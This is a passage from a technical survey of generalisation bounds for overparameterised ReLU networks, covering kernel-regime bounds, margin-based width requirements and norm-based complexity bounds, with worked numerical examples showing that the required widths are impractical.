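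The κ error, nκ/(λ0δ), is much larger than it needs to be. If the linearised network starts with outputs u(0), its weights travel a distance of exactly √((y − u(0))ᵀH(0)⁻¹(y − u(0))). By the triangle inequality, this exceeds √(yᵀH(0)⁻¹y) by at most ‖u(0)‖/√λ0, which is typically about κ√(n/(2λ0)). For n = 1,000 and λ0 = δ = 0.1, that is about 71κ, whereas nκ/(λ0δ) is 100,000κ.

### The complexity of the ball

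Consider all networks whose weights lie within a total distance B of W(0), with no neuron further than R from its start. Arora and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, the Rademacher complexity of this class is at most

(B/√(2n)) · (1 + (2 log(2/δ)/m)^{1/4}) + 2R²√m/κ + R√(2 log(2/δ)).

The B/√(2n) term comes from applying the first section's shifted-ball calculation to the network with its gates frozen. This gives B times the average length of Z(0)ε, divided by n, where ε is the vector of random signs. The mean square of that length is ‖Z(0)‖_F², which is close to n/2 because about half of the gates are on. The factor after B/√(2n) is close to 1 and allows for an initialisation with slightly more than half of the gates on.

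The 2R²√m/κ term accounts for the error from treating the gates as frozen. On a given input, only the neurons with |w_r(0) · x| ≤ R can differ from their linearisation, and the anti-concentration bound limits their share to about 0.8R/κ. Each contributes an error of at most 2R/√m to the output, so the total over m neurons is at most about 1.6R²√m/κ, which the lemma rounds up. R is squared because a larger R increases both the number of neurons that can flip and the error each can cause. The term shrinks as the network widens, despite the factor √m, because R² falls like 1/m.

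The R√(2 log(2/δ)) term covers the chance that more neurons than expected start close to a boundary.

The Rademacher theorem also applies only to a class fixed before the data arrive, but the radius B depends on the labels. The proof therefore applies the theorem simultaneously to balls of radius 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to order √(n/λ0). Rounding B up to the next whole number adds at most about 1/√(2n) to the complexity. The number of balls enters the bound only through a logarithm, which produces the log(n/(λ0δ)) in the small term. R needs no such treatment because it depends only on n, m, δ and λ0, and the condition on the data distribution fixes λ0 in advance.

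When training stops, the training loss is at most 1/√n. The theorem adds twice the complexity to this loss, so the leading term of the bound is 2√(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y/(2n)).

### Why κ cannot be too large or too small

Keeping nκ/(λ0δ) below a constant requires κ to be at most of order λ0δ/n. But the errors from flipped gates grow as κ falls, and only a larger width can reduce them.

The per-neuron distance is R = n/(λ0√(δm)), up to a constant. Substituting it into the gate term gives

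2R²√m/κ = 2n² / (√m λ0² δ κ).

Take n = 1,000 and λ0 = δ = 0.1, and set all unspecified constants to 1. The largest permitted κ is then 10⁻⁵, and the gate term equals 2 × 10¹⁴/√m. It falls below 1 only when m exceeds 4 × 10²⁸. To make it as small as 1/√n, the width must be 4 × 10³¹. The errors in the distance are even more demanding:

| Source of error | Size | Width that brings it down to 1 |
|---|---|---|
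| Gate term in the complexity | 2n²/(√m λ0²δκ) | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| Change in the gradients Z, in the distance | n^{3/2}/(m^{1/4}λ0^{3/2}κ^{1/2}δ^{3/4}) | 10³⁷ |
| Effect of flipped gates on the residual, in the distance | n⁴/(√m λ0³κδ²) | 10⁴⁴ |
| Difference between H(0) and H∞, in the distance | n log^{1/4}(n/δ)/(m^{1/4}λ0) | 9 × 10¹⁶ |

The count by Song and Yang for the whole theorem, n¹⁴/κ², gives 10⁵² before any powers of 1/λ0.

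Three of the four widths in the table contain a factor 1/κ², so much of their size comes from the tiny κ. With the sharper estimate of the starting error, κ could be about 0.01 instead of 10⁻⁵, which would divide each of the three by a million. They would still be far too large to be practical. At 262,144 neurons, the width of Lei and Xie's largest network, the gate term is about 3.9 million even with κ = 1.

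The bound is therefore width-free only in its formula. The width returns as a condition, and no network that anyone can train meets it.

### What the label term measures

Let v_i and λ_i be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of H∞. The label term is then

yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y = Σ_i (v_i · y)² / λ_i.

The bound is small when the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Gradient descent fits these components fastest, so training is also fast for such labels.

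For example, if two inputs are at an angle of 60°, the diagonal entries of H∞ are ½ and the off-diagonal entry is ½ × (2π/3)/(2π) = 1/6. The eigenvalues are 2/3, for the direction (1, 1), and 1/3, for the direction (1, −1). Both label vectors have squared length 2, so equal labels give 2/(2/3) = 3 and opposite labels give 2/(1/3) = 6. The gap grows as the angle shrinks, and at 0.1 radians equal labels give about 2 and opposite labels about 109.

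If the n inputs are orthogonal, H∞ is ½I. Any labels ±1 then give yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y = 2n, and the leading term is √(2 · 2n/n) = 2 for every n. The bound is vacuous, as it should be, because under this kernel the label of one orthogonal input carries no information about the label of another.

In general, the leading term is below 1 only if yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is less than n/2. If the examples are added one at a time, each new one raises yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y by e²/s. Here e is the error when the kernel interpolator fitted to the earlier examples predicts the new label, and s is the part of the new input's kernel value that the earlier inputs do not account for. In the 60° example, the first label adds 2. The interpolator then predicts a third of that label for the second input, so the second label adds 1 if the two labels are equal and 4 if they are opposite.

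Since s is at most ½, the label term is at least twice the sum of the squared errors. The bound can therefore fall below 1 only if these running predictions have a root-mean-square error below ½.

If the labels are fair coin flips, the average of yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is the sum of 1/λ_i. Every diagonal entry of H∞ is ½, so the eigenvalues λ_i average ½ and the sum of their reciprocals is at least 2n. The leading term is therefore about 2 or more at any sample size, so the bound can't wrongly guarantee that a network that has memorised random labels will generalise.

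### Experiments with random labels

Arora and colleagues tested the leading term on the first two classes of MNIST and of CIFAR, using 10,000 training images and 2,000 validation images from each dataset. They scaled every image to length 1 and labelled the classes +1 and −1. The networks had m = 10,000 hidden neurons and κ = 0.01, and they trained the hidden layer by full-batch gradient descent until the squared error converged. They repeated the experiment with a growing share of the labels replaced by coin flips in the training and test data.

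The leading term rose with the share of random labels and closely followed the trend of the test error, measured both as mean absolute error and as classification error. The calculation uses nothing from the trained network, so this agreement is good evidence that the label term reflects part of what makes a dataset difficult.

The experimental result is not evidence for the theorem's guarantee at this width, because the networks were far outside its conditions. Since λ0 cannot exceed ½, the largest κ the theorem allows at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1 is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, some 2,000 times smaller than the value used. The gate term would be at least 8 × 10⁹, again with constants set to 1. When every label is random, the leading term is also too high, at about 2 or more, while the test error is one half.

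A second experiment tested the link with training speed. On both datasets the eigenvalues of H∞ fell quickly. The true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. Gradient descent fitted the true labels faster than the random ones, and it was extremely slow to fit labels built from the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

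### Which functions the theorem can learn

Suppose the labels come from a fixed function, y_i = g(x_i), and yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y stays below some number M however many examples there are. Then on the order of (M + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough for a test loss of ε. Arora and colleagues prove that such an M exists for powers of a linear function. If g(x) = α(β · x)^p, where p is 1 or an even number, then

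√(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y) ≤ 3p |α| ‖β‖^p.

The proof expands the kernel as a power series in the inner product t = x · x′, with a term t/4 and terms in t², t⁴ and so on, all with positive coefficients. H∞ is therefore at least as large as the matrix from any single term, meaning that their difference has no negative eigenvalues. A larger matrix has a smaller inverse, so the label term is at most what that single matrix would give. For a linear function with α = 1, the t/4 term gives yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y ≤ 4‖β‖².

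The bound also covers sums of such functions, because the square root of the label term obeys the triangle inequality. These sums include quadratic forms xᵀAx, for which the square root of the label term is at most six times the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of A. They also include cos(β · x) − 1 and, for ‖β‖ ≤ 1, the function z·arctan(z/2) with z = β · x. The earlier theorem in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* does not cover the arctangent example because it requires a power series that converges much faster.

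These guarantees depend on the dimension d through the norm of β, although d does not appear in them explicitly. For a linear target, a leading term of 0.1 requires n = 800‖β‖². If ‖β‖ = 1 and the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, a typical label is about 1/√d, so for large d a network that always outputs zero would do as well as the bound guarantees. For labels of typical size 1, ‖β‖ must be about √d, which makes the sample size about 800d. If the target is the p-th power of the same linear function, the guarantee requires on the order of d^p examples.

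Odd powers from 3 upwards are missing because a network without bias terms always computes a linear function plus an even one, whatever its width and however long it trains. This follows from the identity ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. A cubic function on the whole sphere cannot be written as such a sum. Adding a constant coordinate to every input removes this restriction.

### Limits of the theorem

Only the hidden layer trains, so the ball in the proof does not have to include any movement of the output weights.

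The smallest eigenvalue λ0 must also stay away from zero, and it appears in the conditions on κ, m and the training time. It tends to fall as the sample size n grows, which tightens all three conditions. The label term may not get worse, however, because two near-duplicate inputs with the same label add almost nothing to it, even though they make λ0 tiny. The conditions depend on λ0 because the analysis covers training until the network has fitted every component of the labels, including those that converge slowly.

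Noisy labels keep the bound from approaching zero at any width, because the weights must travel far to fit the noise exactly. Suppose each label is g(x_i) plus independent noise of variance σ². On average the noise adds σ² Σ 1/λ_i to the label term, which is at least 2nσ², so the leading term is at least about 2σ however large n becomes.

### Newer bounds that follow the training run

Stopping early deals with both the noise and the smallest eigenvalue. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* bounds the excess risk, the gap between the network's risk and that of the best possible predictor, for ReLU networks of any depth trained by gradient descent on the mean squared error. With a constant step size, training runs for only about n^{1/(2β+γ)} steps. β measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel, and β = ½ means the target is in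 the kernel's function space. γ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the kernel's eigenvalues decay, and is (d − 1)/d for two-layer networks with inputs spread evenly over the sphere. Label components along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues barely change in so few steps, so the conditions no longer involve λ0.

The excess risk is then of order n^{−2β/(2β+γ)} up to logarithms, which is the best rate any method can guarantee for such problems. The starting weights have κ = 1 and come in cancelling pairs, so there is no upper limit on κ to satisfy. The error from finite width falls only like m^{−1/3}. The width must also grow with d³, because the proof compares the network with its linearisation at every point of the sphere, not just at the training inputs.

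For one hidden layer, β = ½ and γ = 1, the sufficient width is the larger of d³n^{3.5} and n^{7.5}, up to constants and logarithms. With δ = 0.1, the result also requires at least about 7 × 10¹⁰ examples.

A different approach measures the training run instead of predicting it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, bound the generalisation gap mainly by

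Γ = (2/n) · √(L_S(start) − L_S(end)) · √( Σ_i ∫ ‖∇ℓ_i‖² dt ),

where ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss on example i and the integral runs over the training time. No ball around W(0) is needed, and neither κ nor m has to satisfy a condition. The starting weights enter through the starting loss and through the gradients along the path.

For a fixed kernel, a zero start and the squared error, Γ is at most √(K_max) · √(yᵀK⁻¹y) · ‖y‖/n, where K is the kernel matrix and K_max bounds its diagonal. With H∞ as the kernel and labels ±1, this is √(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y/(2n)), half of the leading term of Arora and colleagues. For wide networks in general, Chen and colleagues give a simpler version that replaces the label term with the ratio of the largest to the smallest kernel eigenvalue, multiplied by the size of the starting residual. This version is less useful because the ratio is at least 1, so after training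 to convergence the bound does not shrink with n and no longer distinguishes true labels from random ones.

Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 400 hidden neurons on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs. Γ followed the true generalisation gap closely and rose with the share of random labels, while an older norm-based bound was 12,557. But the full theorem adds an error to Γ. For non-convex losses this error can be of order √(T/n) after training time T, so it is no longer small once T is comparable to n. The theorem also assumes that gradients change smoothly with the weights, which excludes ReLU, and the experiment used Softplus, a smooth approximation to it.

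When a proof tracks the size of the weights instead of their movement, the bound again depends explicitly on the width. Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, study smooth activations, a weight penalty and He initialisation with variance 2/m in the hidden layer. If both layers train, their bound is 2/√n times a factor that starts at 1 + 2(d + m) and grows with every step when the weight penalty is below 1. For d = 1,024, m = 262,144 and n = 13,007, the bound is about 9,200 before training begins, far above the bound of 144 from counting weights.

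Their n^{−1/2} rate also assumes that the n examples are independent of the training data, so it describes how accurately a fresh sample measures the network's loss. Without that assumption, the rate for a network with one output is n^{−1/(d+1)}, which is 0.99 at these values of n and d.

In the mean-field scaling, neurons move a distance of order 1, so R cannot be small. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) bounds how steeply the function learned by a wide network can change, and a standard Rademacher argument turns this into a generalisation bound. The initial distribution must be sub-Gaussian and independent of the width, but κ does not have to be small.

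| Source | Network | Role of the initial scale | Role of the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | One hidden ReLU layer | κ at most of order λ0δ/n | Absent from the bound, but at least κ⁻² times a polynomial |
| *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* | ReLU, any depth, stopped early | κ = 1 with a zero starting function | Error falling like m^{−1/3} |
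| Chen and colleagues | Any network with smooth gradients | Through the starting loss and the path | Only through the measured gradients |
| Nguwi and Privault | One hidden layer, smooth activation | Variance fixed at 2/m | Grows in proportion to d + m |
| *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* | One hidden ReLU layer, 1/m scaling | Any fixed scale | Wide-network limit |

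## Narrower and deeper networks when the classes are separated by a margin

λ0 enters the width for the squared error because the network must fit every component of the labels. Classification needs only the right sign on each example. Its usual loss is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y f(x))) for a label y = ±1, which falls as y f(x) grows and flattens out once an example is well on the correct side. One direction in weight space that improves all the examples at once is enough to bring this loss close to zero.

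Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, used this to replace the power of n in the required width with a power of log n. Their network is the two-layer ReLU network of the previous sections, with fixed output signs and κ = 1.

### A margin averaged over the Gaussian law

Assign to every possible starting weight vector z a vector v(z) of length at most 1, the direction in which a neuron that starts at z should move. Neurons with output sign −1 move the opposite way. The assumption is that some assignment satisfies, for every training example,

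y_i · E_z[ v(z) · x_i · 1{z · x_i > 0} ] ≥ γ,

where z follows the Gaussian law N(0, I) and γ > 0 is the margin. Since v(z) · x_i is at most 1 and the gate is on for half of all z, γ is at most ½.

The condition does not involve the width. The initial weights of a network with m neurons are m independent samples from the Gaussian distribution, and moving each neuron r by a_r v(w_r(0))/√m gives a total movement U of length at most 1. In the linearised network, this movement raises y_i f(x_i) by the average of m independent numbers between −1 and 1, each with expected value at least γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, all n averages are at least γ − √(2 ln(n/δ)/m) with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 13,007, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, about 10,000 neurons are enough to keep every average above γ/2 with this probability.

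The number of examples n enters only through a union bound over n averages, so the dependence on n is logarithmic. The proof for the squared error had to control a whole n by n matrix instead.

### From the margin to the width

With probability 1 − δ, the starting outputs on the training inputs are all at most √(2 ln(4n/δ)) in size. To reach an average loss of ε, it is enough to move along U until every example has overcome its starting output and gained about ln(4/ε) more. The distance this takes is

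B = 4(√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))/γ,

where the factor 4 leaves room for the margin lost to sampling and to flipped gates.

Gradient descent follows its own path, and the proof compares it with the point W(0) + BU. Let q be the average steepness of the loss over the examples, a number between 0 and 1. A step of size η moves each neuron by at most ηq/√m, and it moves the weights forward along U by at least ηq times the remaining margin. Until the loss is small, the weights also stay within about B of the comparison point, so they cannot go further than about 2B along U. The sum of all the ηq is therefore at most 4B/γ, however many steps training takes, and no neuron moves further than

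R = 4B/(γ√m).

Here 1/γ² and logarithms replace the n/λ0 in the corresponding distance for the squared error.

A neuron whose gate flips on x_i does two kinds of damage. It may lose its contribution to U, which costs at most B times the share of flipped neurons. Its starting weight also contributes an error of up to R/√m to the output, and over all flipped neurons this adds up to √m·R = 4B/γ times the share. The gain along U is about Bγ, so the share must be of order γ². By the anti-concentration bound, the share is at most about 0.8R, and the theorem's condition amounts to R ≤ γ²/16, or

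m ≥ 4096 B²/γ⁶.

Since B contains 1/γ, the width grows like 1/γ⁸. For a starting scale κ, the same calculation puts κ² in the denominator of the width and multiplies the starting outputs in B by κ. As before, a small κ therefore requires a larger width, while a large κ reduces the width only a little.

The required width is still impractical despite the logarithm. With n = 13,007 and δ = ε = 0.05, the formula gives 1.6 billion neurons at the largest possible margin, γ = ½, about 6,000 times the width of Lei and Xie's largest network. At γ = 0.1 it gives 6 × 10¹⁴. The improvement is in how slowly the width grows with n, since a million times more data would raise either number by only about half.

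The test error of the best iterate is at most

2ε + 16(√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))/(γ²√n) + 6√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The middle term is √m·R/√n, a bound on the Rademacher complexity of networks in which each neuron's weights stay within distance R of their initial values. This bound holds whether or not gates flip, so the proof needs stable gates only for the training error. The term falls below 1 at about 430,000 examples when γ = ½ and at about 330 million when γ = 0.1. For stochastic gradient descent that uses a fresh example at each step, the required width does not depend on n, and about 1/(γ²ε) examples are enough for a test error of ε.

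### How the margin differs from the smallest eigenvalue

Ji and Telgarsky relate γ to the kernel matrix H∞ through

γ₁² = min over q of Σ_ij q_i q_j y_i y_j H∞_ij,

where the weights q_i are non-negative and add up to 1. The margin γ lies between γ₁² and γ₁. The smallest eigenvalue λ0 is a minimum of the same kind of sum over all coefficient vectors of length 1, whatever their signs, whereas γ₁ allows only vectors whose signs match the labels.

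For the two inputs from earlier at an angle of 0.1 radians, λ0 is 0.018 whatever their labels are. If the labels are equal, γ₁ is 0.70 and γ is at least 0.49, close to its maximum. If they are opposite, γ₁ is 0.096. Near-duplicates with the same label therefore make λ0 small without harming the margin.

For arbitrary labels, the margin gives no improvement. If every two inputs are at least θ apart, even after the sign of one is flipped, a result that Ji and Telgarsky quote gives λ0 ≥ θ/(100n²). The guaranteed margin is then θ/(100n³). The width bound contains the inverse eighth power of this margin, and therefore a factor of n²⁴.

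If the labels are fair coin flips, setting every q_i to 1/n gives a sum whose average is 1/(2n), so γ₁ is typically at most of order 1/√n. (Ji and Telgarsky give the bound as 1/√(20n), but orthogonal inputs give exactly 1/√(2n), so their constant is too small.) The middle term of the test bound then grows like √n, as expected for labels that cannot be predicted.

Two constructed cases have larger margins. If a linear classifier separates the data with margin γ₀, giving every neuron the same direction yields γ = γ₀/2. In the second case, noisy 2-XOR, the first two of d coordinates are (±1, 0) for one class and (0, ±1) for the other, and the remaining coordinates are random signs, all scaled to give unit length. No linear classifier separates these classes, but Ji and Telgarsky construct an assignment v with γ ≥ 1/(60d). If the training set contains all 2^d such points, γ is therefore at least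 of order 1/log n. This margin gives a sample size of order d² for stochastic gradient descent in the infinite-width limit, which matches a known lower bound for kernel classifiers on this problem.

Some dependence of the width on γ is unavoidable in this kind of proof. On noisy 2-XOR with d ≥ 20, a network with at most √(d − 2)/4 neurons has probability one half of starting with gradients that cannot separate the classes. The proof therefore needs a width of at least order 1/√γ, which is far below the 1/γ⁸ that the theorem uses. Narrower networks may learn the task by leaving the lazy regime.

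### Deep networks and their gradients at the start

Ji and Telgarsky's argument relies on the output doubling when the hidden weights double. This fails when several layers are trained, because doubling the weights of L layers multiplies the output by 2^L.

Before either result, Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang proved in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* that stochastic gradient descent on networks with two or three layers can compete with a smaller target network whose activations are very smooth. The width was polynomial in 1/ε and in constants that measure this smoothness. Their three-layer analysis also covers some behaviour that the neural tangent kernel does not capture.

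Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the small target network with a linear model built from the trained network's own starting weights. Their network has L layers of weights, all trained, and a factor √m in front. The hidden weights start with the He variance 2/m and the output weights with variance 1/m. The linear model is

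F(x) = f_W(0)(x) + ⟨∇f_W(0)(x), V⟩,

where f_W(0) is the starting function and V contains one matrix per layer, each with Frobenius norm at most B/√m. Cao and Gu call the gradients in this formula neural tangent random features. After one pass over n examples, the expected error rate of a randomly chosen iterate is at most

4 · (the lowest average logistic loss of any such F on the n examples) + O( LB/√n + √(log(1/δ)/n) ).

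The width does not appear because the gradients have size of order √m, which cancels the 1/√m in the norm of V.

He scaling keeps the bound under control as depth grows, because hidden vectors stay roughly the same length from layer to layer. With variance 1/m, the kernel would shrink exponentially with depth. The earlier problem of gates flipping with variance 2/m does not arise, because the factor in front is √m, not 1/√m. For two layers, the function at initialisation is the same as under root-width scaling with κ² = 2 and Gaussian output weights.

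Near W(0) the network is almost linear in its weights, so the logistic loss is almost convex, and the usual analysis of gradient descent on convex functions bounds the total loss along the path. Each iterate depends only on earlier examples, so its error on the next example is an unbiased estimate of its test error. Averaging these errors over the path gives the bound without using Rademacher complexity.

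However, the width must be of order n⁷, times a polynomial in L and B. The proof adds up the lengths of all n steps as if they pointed the same way, and requires the linearisation to be accurate to within about LB/√n along this whole path. Together, these require a width of order (√n)¹⁴ = n⁷.

If B is large enough for the linear model to fit the data, the bound becomes L√(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n), up to logarithmic factors, where Θ is the kernel matrix of all the layers. This resembles the square-loss bound of the previous section. Any vector whose entries have the same signs as the labels and absolute value at least 1 can replace y, since a classifier need not match the labels exactly.

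Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?*, removed the n⁷. They showed that a constant linearisation error is good enough, so the width needs only a polynomial in L and B and a power of log(n/δ). Gradient descent then reaches at most three times the training loss of the best linear model. The error rate on new data is at most twice the training loss, plus an O(√(log(1/δ)/n)) term and the smaller of these two quantities, up to logarithms:

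- 4^L L²B √(m/n), which suits narrow networks;
- L^(3/2)B/√n + L^(11/3)B^(4/3)/m^(1/6), which suits wide ones.

For narrow networks, the factor 4^L is about a million at ten layers. For wide networks, the last term falls so slowly that matching the rate 1/√n requires a width of order n³. Chen, Cao and colleagues avoid both problems for one pass of stochastic gradient descent, bounding the expected error by 8L²B²/n + 8 log(2/δ)/n plus 24 times the best linear loss.

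### Faster rates and the price of depth

With full-batch gradient descent, the bounds above shrink like 1/√n. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) improves this to an expected logistic loss of order L⁶/(nγ²), up to logarithmic factors and averaged over the training run. The dependence on n and γ is the best possible. The starting weights come in cancelling pairs, with the side effect that the initial gradients are zero in every hidden layer except the last, so only that layer contributes to the margin.

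The proof uses a reference network at distance 2 log(T)/γ from W(0), in the direction that achieves the margin, where T is the number of steps. It shows that the reference has a training loss of at most 1/T and that gradient descent stays within a distance of order log(T)/γ of it. In a ball of this radius, the Rademacher complexity is of order 1/(γ√n). A theorem for smooth losses then bounds the generalisation gap by √(training loss) times the complexity, plus the complexity squared. When the training loss is tiny, the squared term dominates.

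Flipped gates could still spoil the complexity estimate, because in a deep network a flip in one layer changes the inputs of all later layers. For a given input, the network is a product of weight matrices and diagonal zero-one matrices that record the gates. Near the reference network, the gate matrices differ from their starting values in few entries. The proof shows that the part of the random product between two of these sparse differences has a spectral norm of order at most 1/L, as long as each difference affects at most a fraction of about 1/(L² log m) of the neurons. The effects of the flips therefore do not compound across layers, and the complexity has no exponential factor in L.

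The loss on unseen inputs must also stay bounded, which requires control over the whole input sphere. The number of points in a fine enough grid on the sphere is exponential in dL, but the width depends only on its logarithm. The training guarantee needs a width of order L¹⁶/γ⁸, compared with L²²/γ⁸ in the earlier analysis by Chen, Cao and colleagues. The risk bound needs a width of order n³L¹⁶d/γ⁸, which again grows polynomially with n. It is an open question whether a deep ReLU network of polylogarithmic width can reach the same rate. According to the paper, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that a two-layer network can.

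An experiment on noisy 2-XOR data supports the rate, but with networks far narrower than the theory requires. Two-layer networks with 128 neurons, trained for 500 steps, had a test error of about 0.15d²/n, both when n varied at d = 6 and when d varied at n = 64. The proved margin at d = 6 is 1/360, so the factor 1/γ⁸ in the required width is alone about 3 × 10²⁰.

Two papers from June 2026 prove optimal rates for deep networks trained on the squared error. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* gives the rates for ReLU networks that appear in the previous section (the γ in those rates is unrelated to the margin). *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers bounded smooth activations such as tanh. When the target lies in the kernel's function space and nothing is known about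 the eigenvalues, both papers prove that gradient descent reaches an excess risk of order n^(−1/2) at the widths in the table.

| Source | Loss and network | Sufficient width, up to logarithms | Bound on new data, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | Logistic, one hidden ReLU layer | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²√n) |
| Cao and Gu | Logistic, deep ReLU | n⁷ times a polynomial in L and B | Best linear loss + LB/√n |
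| Chen, Cao and colleagues | Logistic, deep ReLU, one pass | Polynomial in L and B | Best linear loss + L²B²/n |
| *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* | Logistic, deep ReLU | n³L¹⁶d/γ⁸ | L⁶/(γ²n) |
| *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* | Squared, deep ReLU | The larger of L²²d³n^3.5 and L¹⁴n^7.5 | n^(−1/2) |
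| Zhou and colleagues | Squared, deep, smooth activation | C^L d n^2.5 | C^L n^(−1/2) |

The smooth case needs fewer neurons per example because no gates flip. The squared distance between the trained network and its infinite-width kernel counterpart falls as 1/m, whereas the ReLU proof gives only a rate of m^(−1/3). With stochastic gradient descent, the power of n for smooth activations rises from 2.5 to 3.

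In exchange, the smooth result depends exponentially on depth, through a factor C^L whose constant C depends on the activation. This matters less for shallow networks. At five layers, L¹⁴ is about 6 billion, and C^L is larger only if C exceeds 90. However, the constant also multiplies the risk, and extra width does not remove it there.

### Real data and noisy labels

Ji and Telgarsky calculate γ for constructed distributions, not for images. A single pair of examples is enough to limit it from above. If two inputs with opposite labels are at an angle θ, adding their margin conditions gives

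γ ≤ ½ [ (1 − θ/π) sin(θ/2) + θ/π ],

which is about 0.41θ for small angles. Two images from different classes with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are at an angle of 0.32, so γ is at most 0.12 and the sufficient width is above 10¹⁴. The most confusable pair in the dataset sets this limit, even if every other example is easy.

Label noise is worse because the test bound requires the margin condition for almost every pair (x, y) that the distribution can produce, and no positive γ satisfies it if the same input can appear with either label. On a fixed training set with distinct inputs, the margin stays positive but shrinks as n grows. If a random fraction ρ of the labels is wrong, we can give each wrong example a weight proportional to 1 − ρ and each correct one a weight proportional to ρ. The weighted labels then average to zero at every input, as random labels do, and the same calculation as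 for coin flips shows that γ₁ is typically at most about 1/√(8ρ(1 − ρ)n). With 1% noise and 13,007 examples, this is 0.03. The term 1/(γ²√n) then grows with n, although a classifier that predicted the correct labels would have only 1% error.

Bounds that compare the network with the best linear model tolerate some noise, because they do not require every example to have a margin. Chen, Cao and colleagues allow a fraction of the training examples to violate it. But these bounds multiply the best logistic loss by a constant, and noise keeps that loss above zero. With a fraction ρ of random label errors, no predictor has an expected logistic loss below −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ), which is 0.056 at 1% noise. If B stays fixed as n grows, the linear model's training loss cannot fall much below this either. Cao and Gu's factor of 4 then gives an error bound of about 0.22, and the factor of 24 in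 the faster bound gives about 1.3, which is vacuous however many examples there are.

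## Bounds for every network near a given starting matrix

The bounds in the last two sections rely on proofs about training that require widths too large to build. One can instead prove a bound without analysing training: fix W(0), bound the Rademacher complexity of the class of all networks within some distance of it, train a network by any method, and measure how far its weights have moved. This guarantee holds at any width, whether or not gates flip. But it cannot predict the distance, so it explains good test error only when the measured distance is small.

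Most of this work trains both layers, so the output weights appear explicitly:

f(x) = Σ_j v_j ReLU(w_j · x), with j running from 1 to m.

The sum has no scaling factor in front of it. The Frobenius norm of the output layer, ‖V‖_F with V = (v_1, …, v_m), plays that role instead. Inputs still have length 1.

### Two sources of complexity

Adding and subtracting the starting features splits the network into two parts:

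f(x) = Σ_j v_j ReLU(w_j(0) · x) + Σ_j v_j [ReLU(w_j · x) − ReLU(w_j(0) · x)].

The first sum is a linear function of V. Its inputs are the m numbers ReLU(w_j(0) · x), which are random features that training does not change. The second sum is the effect of moving the hidden weights. The complexity of the whole is at most the sum of the complexities of these two parts.

The first part needs only the calculation for a ball of linear functions, with feature vectors in place of the x_i. If ‖V‖_F is at most R_V, the complexity is at most R_V √(S/n), where

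S = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_j ReLU(w_j(0) · x_i)²

is the average squared length of a feature vector. This is the random-feature term, and it is there even if the hidden layer stays where it started.

In the second part, neuron j contributes at most |v_j| ‖w_j − w_j(0)‖, because ReLU never changes faster than its input. A single neuron is no harder to control than a linear predictor, but a careless sum over all m neurons introduces a factor of √m.

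### Four earlier bounds

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, counted how many functions it takes to approximate every network in the class. For two layers and one output, as Lei and Xie restate it, their bound is of order 1/√n times

‖W‖_σ ‖V − V(0)‖_F + ‖W − W(0)‖_{1,2} ‖V‖_F.

Here ‖·‖_σ is the spectral norm. The (1,2)-norm sums the sizes of the neurons' weight changes, while the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. When all neurons move by similar amounts, the (1,2)-norm can be √m times as large as the Frobenius norm, a factor of 512 at m = 2^18. Neyshabur and colleagues found that neurons in trained hidden layers usually do move by similar amounts, and that the (1,2)-norm term makes the bound grow with width.

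Neyshabur and colleagues decomposed the network by neuron instead of by layer. They fixed a cap α_j on |v_j| and a cap β_j on the distance neuron j may move, and proved that the complexity is at most a constant times

(1/√n) Σ_j α_j (β_j + the root mean square of w_j(0) · x_i over the training inputs).

This has no √m penalty, but the caps must not depend on the data, and how far each neuron will move is unknown in advance. To cover every trained network, they applied the theorem to a grid of possible caps. The grid has m dimensions, which adds a term of order √(m/n). For Lei and Xie's largest network, with n = 13,007 and m = 2^18, this term alone is about 4.5, ignoring constant factors.

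They suspected that the extra term was an artefact of the proof, and gave a second bound that almost removes it by replacing the Frobenius norms with norms that weigh the largest neurons more heavily. This leaves the distance unchanged if all neurons move equally, but multiplies it by √m/e if only one neuron moves, a factor of 188 at this width.

Daniely and Granot (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks*, bounded the number of bits needed to describe each network approximately. The resulting generalisation bound is of order ‖V‖_F (‖W(0)‖_σ + ‖W − W(0)‖_F)/√n and depends only logarithmically on the width and the input dimension. According to Lei and Xie, its constants are too hard to track for a numerical comparison.

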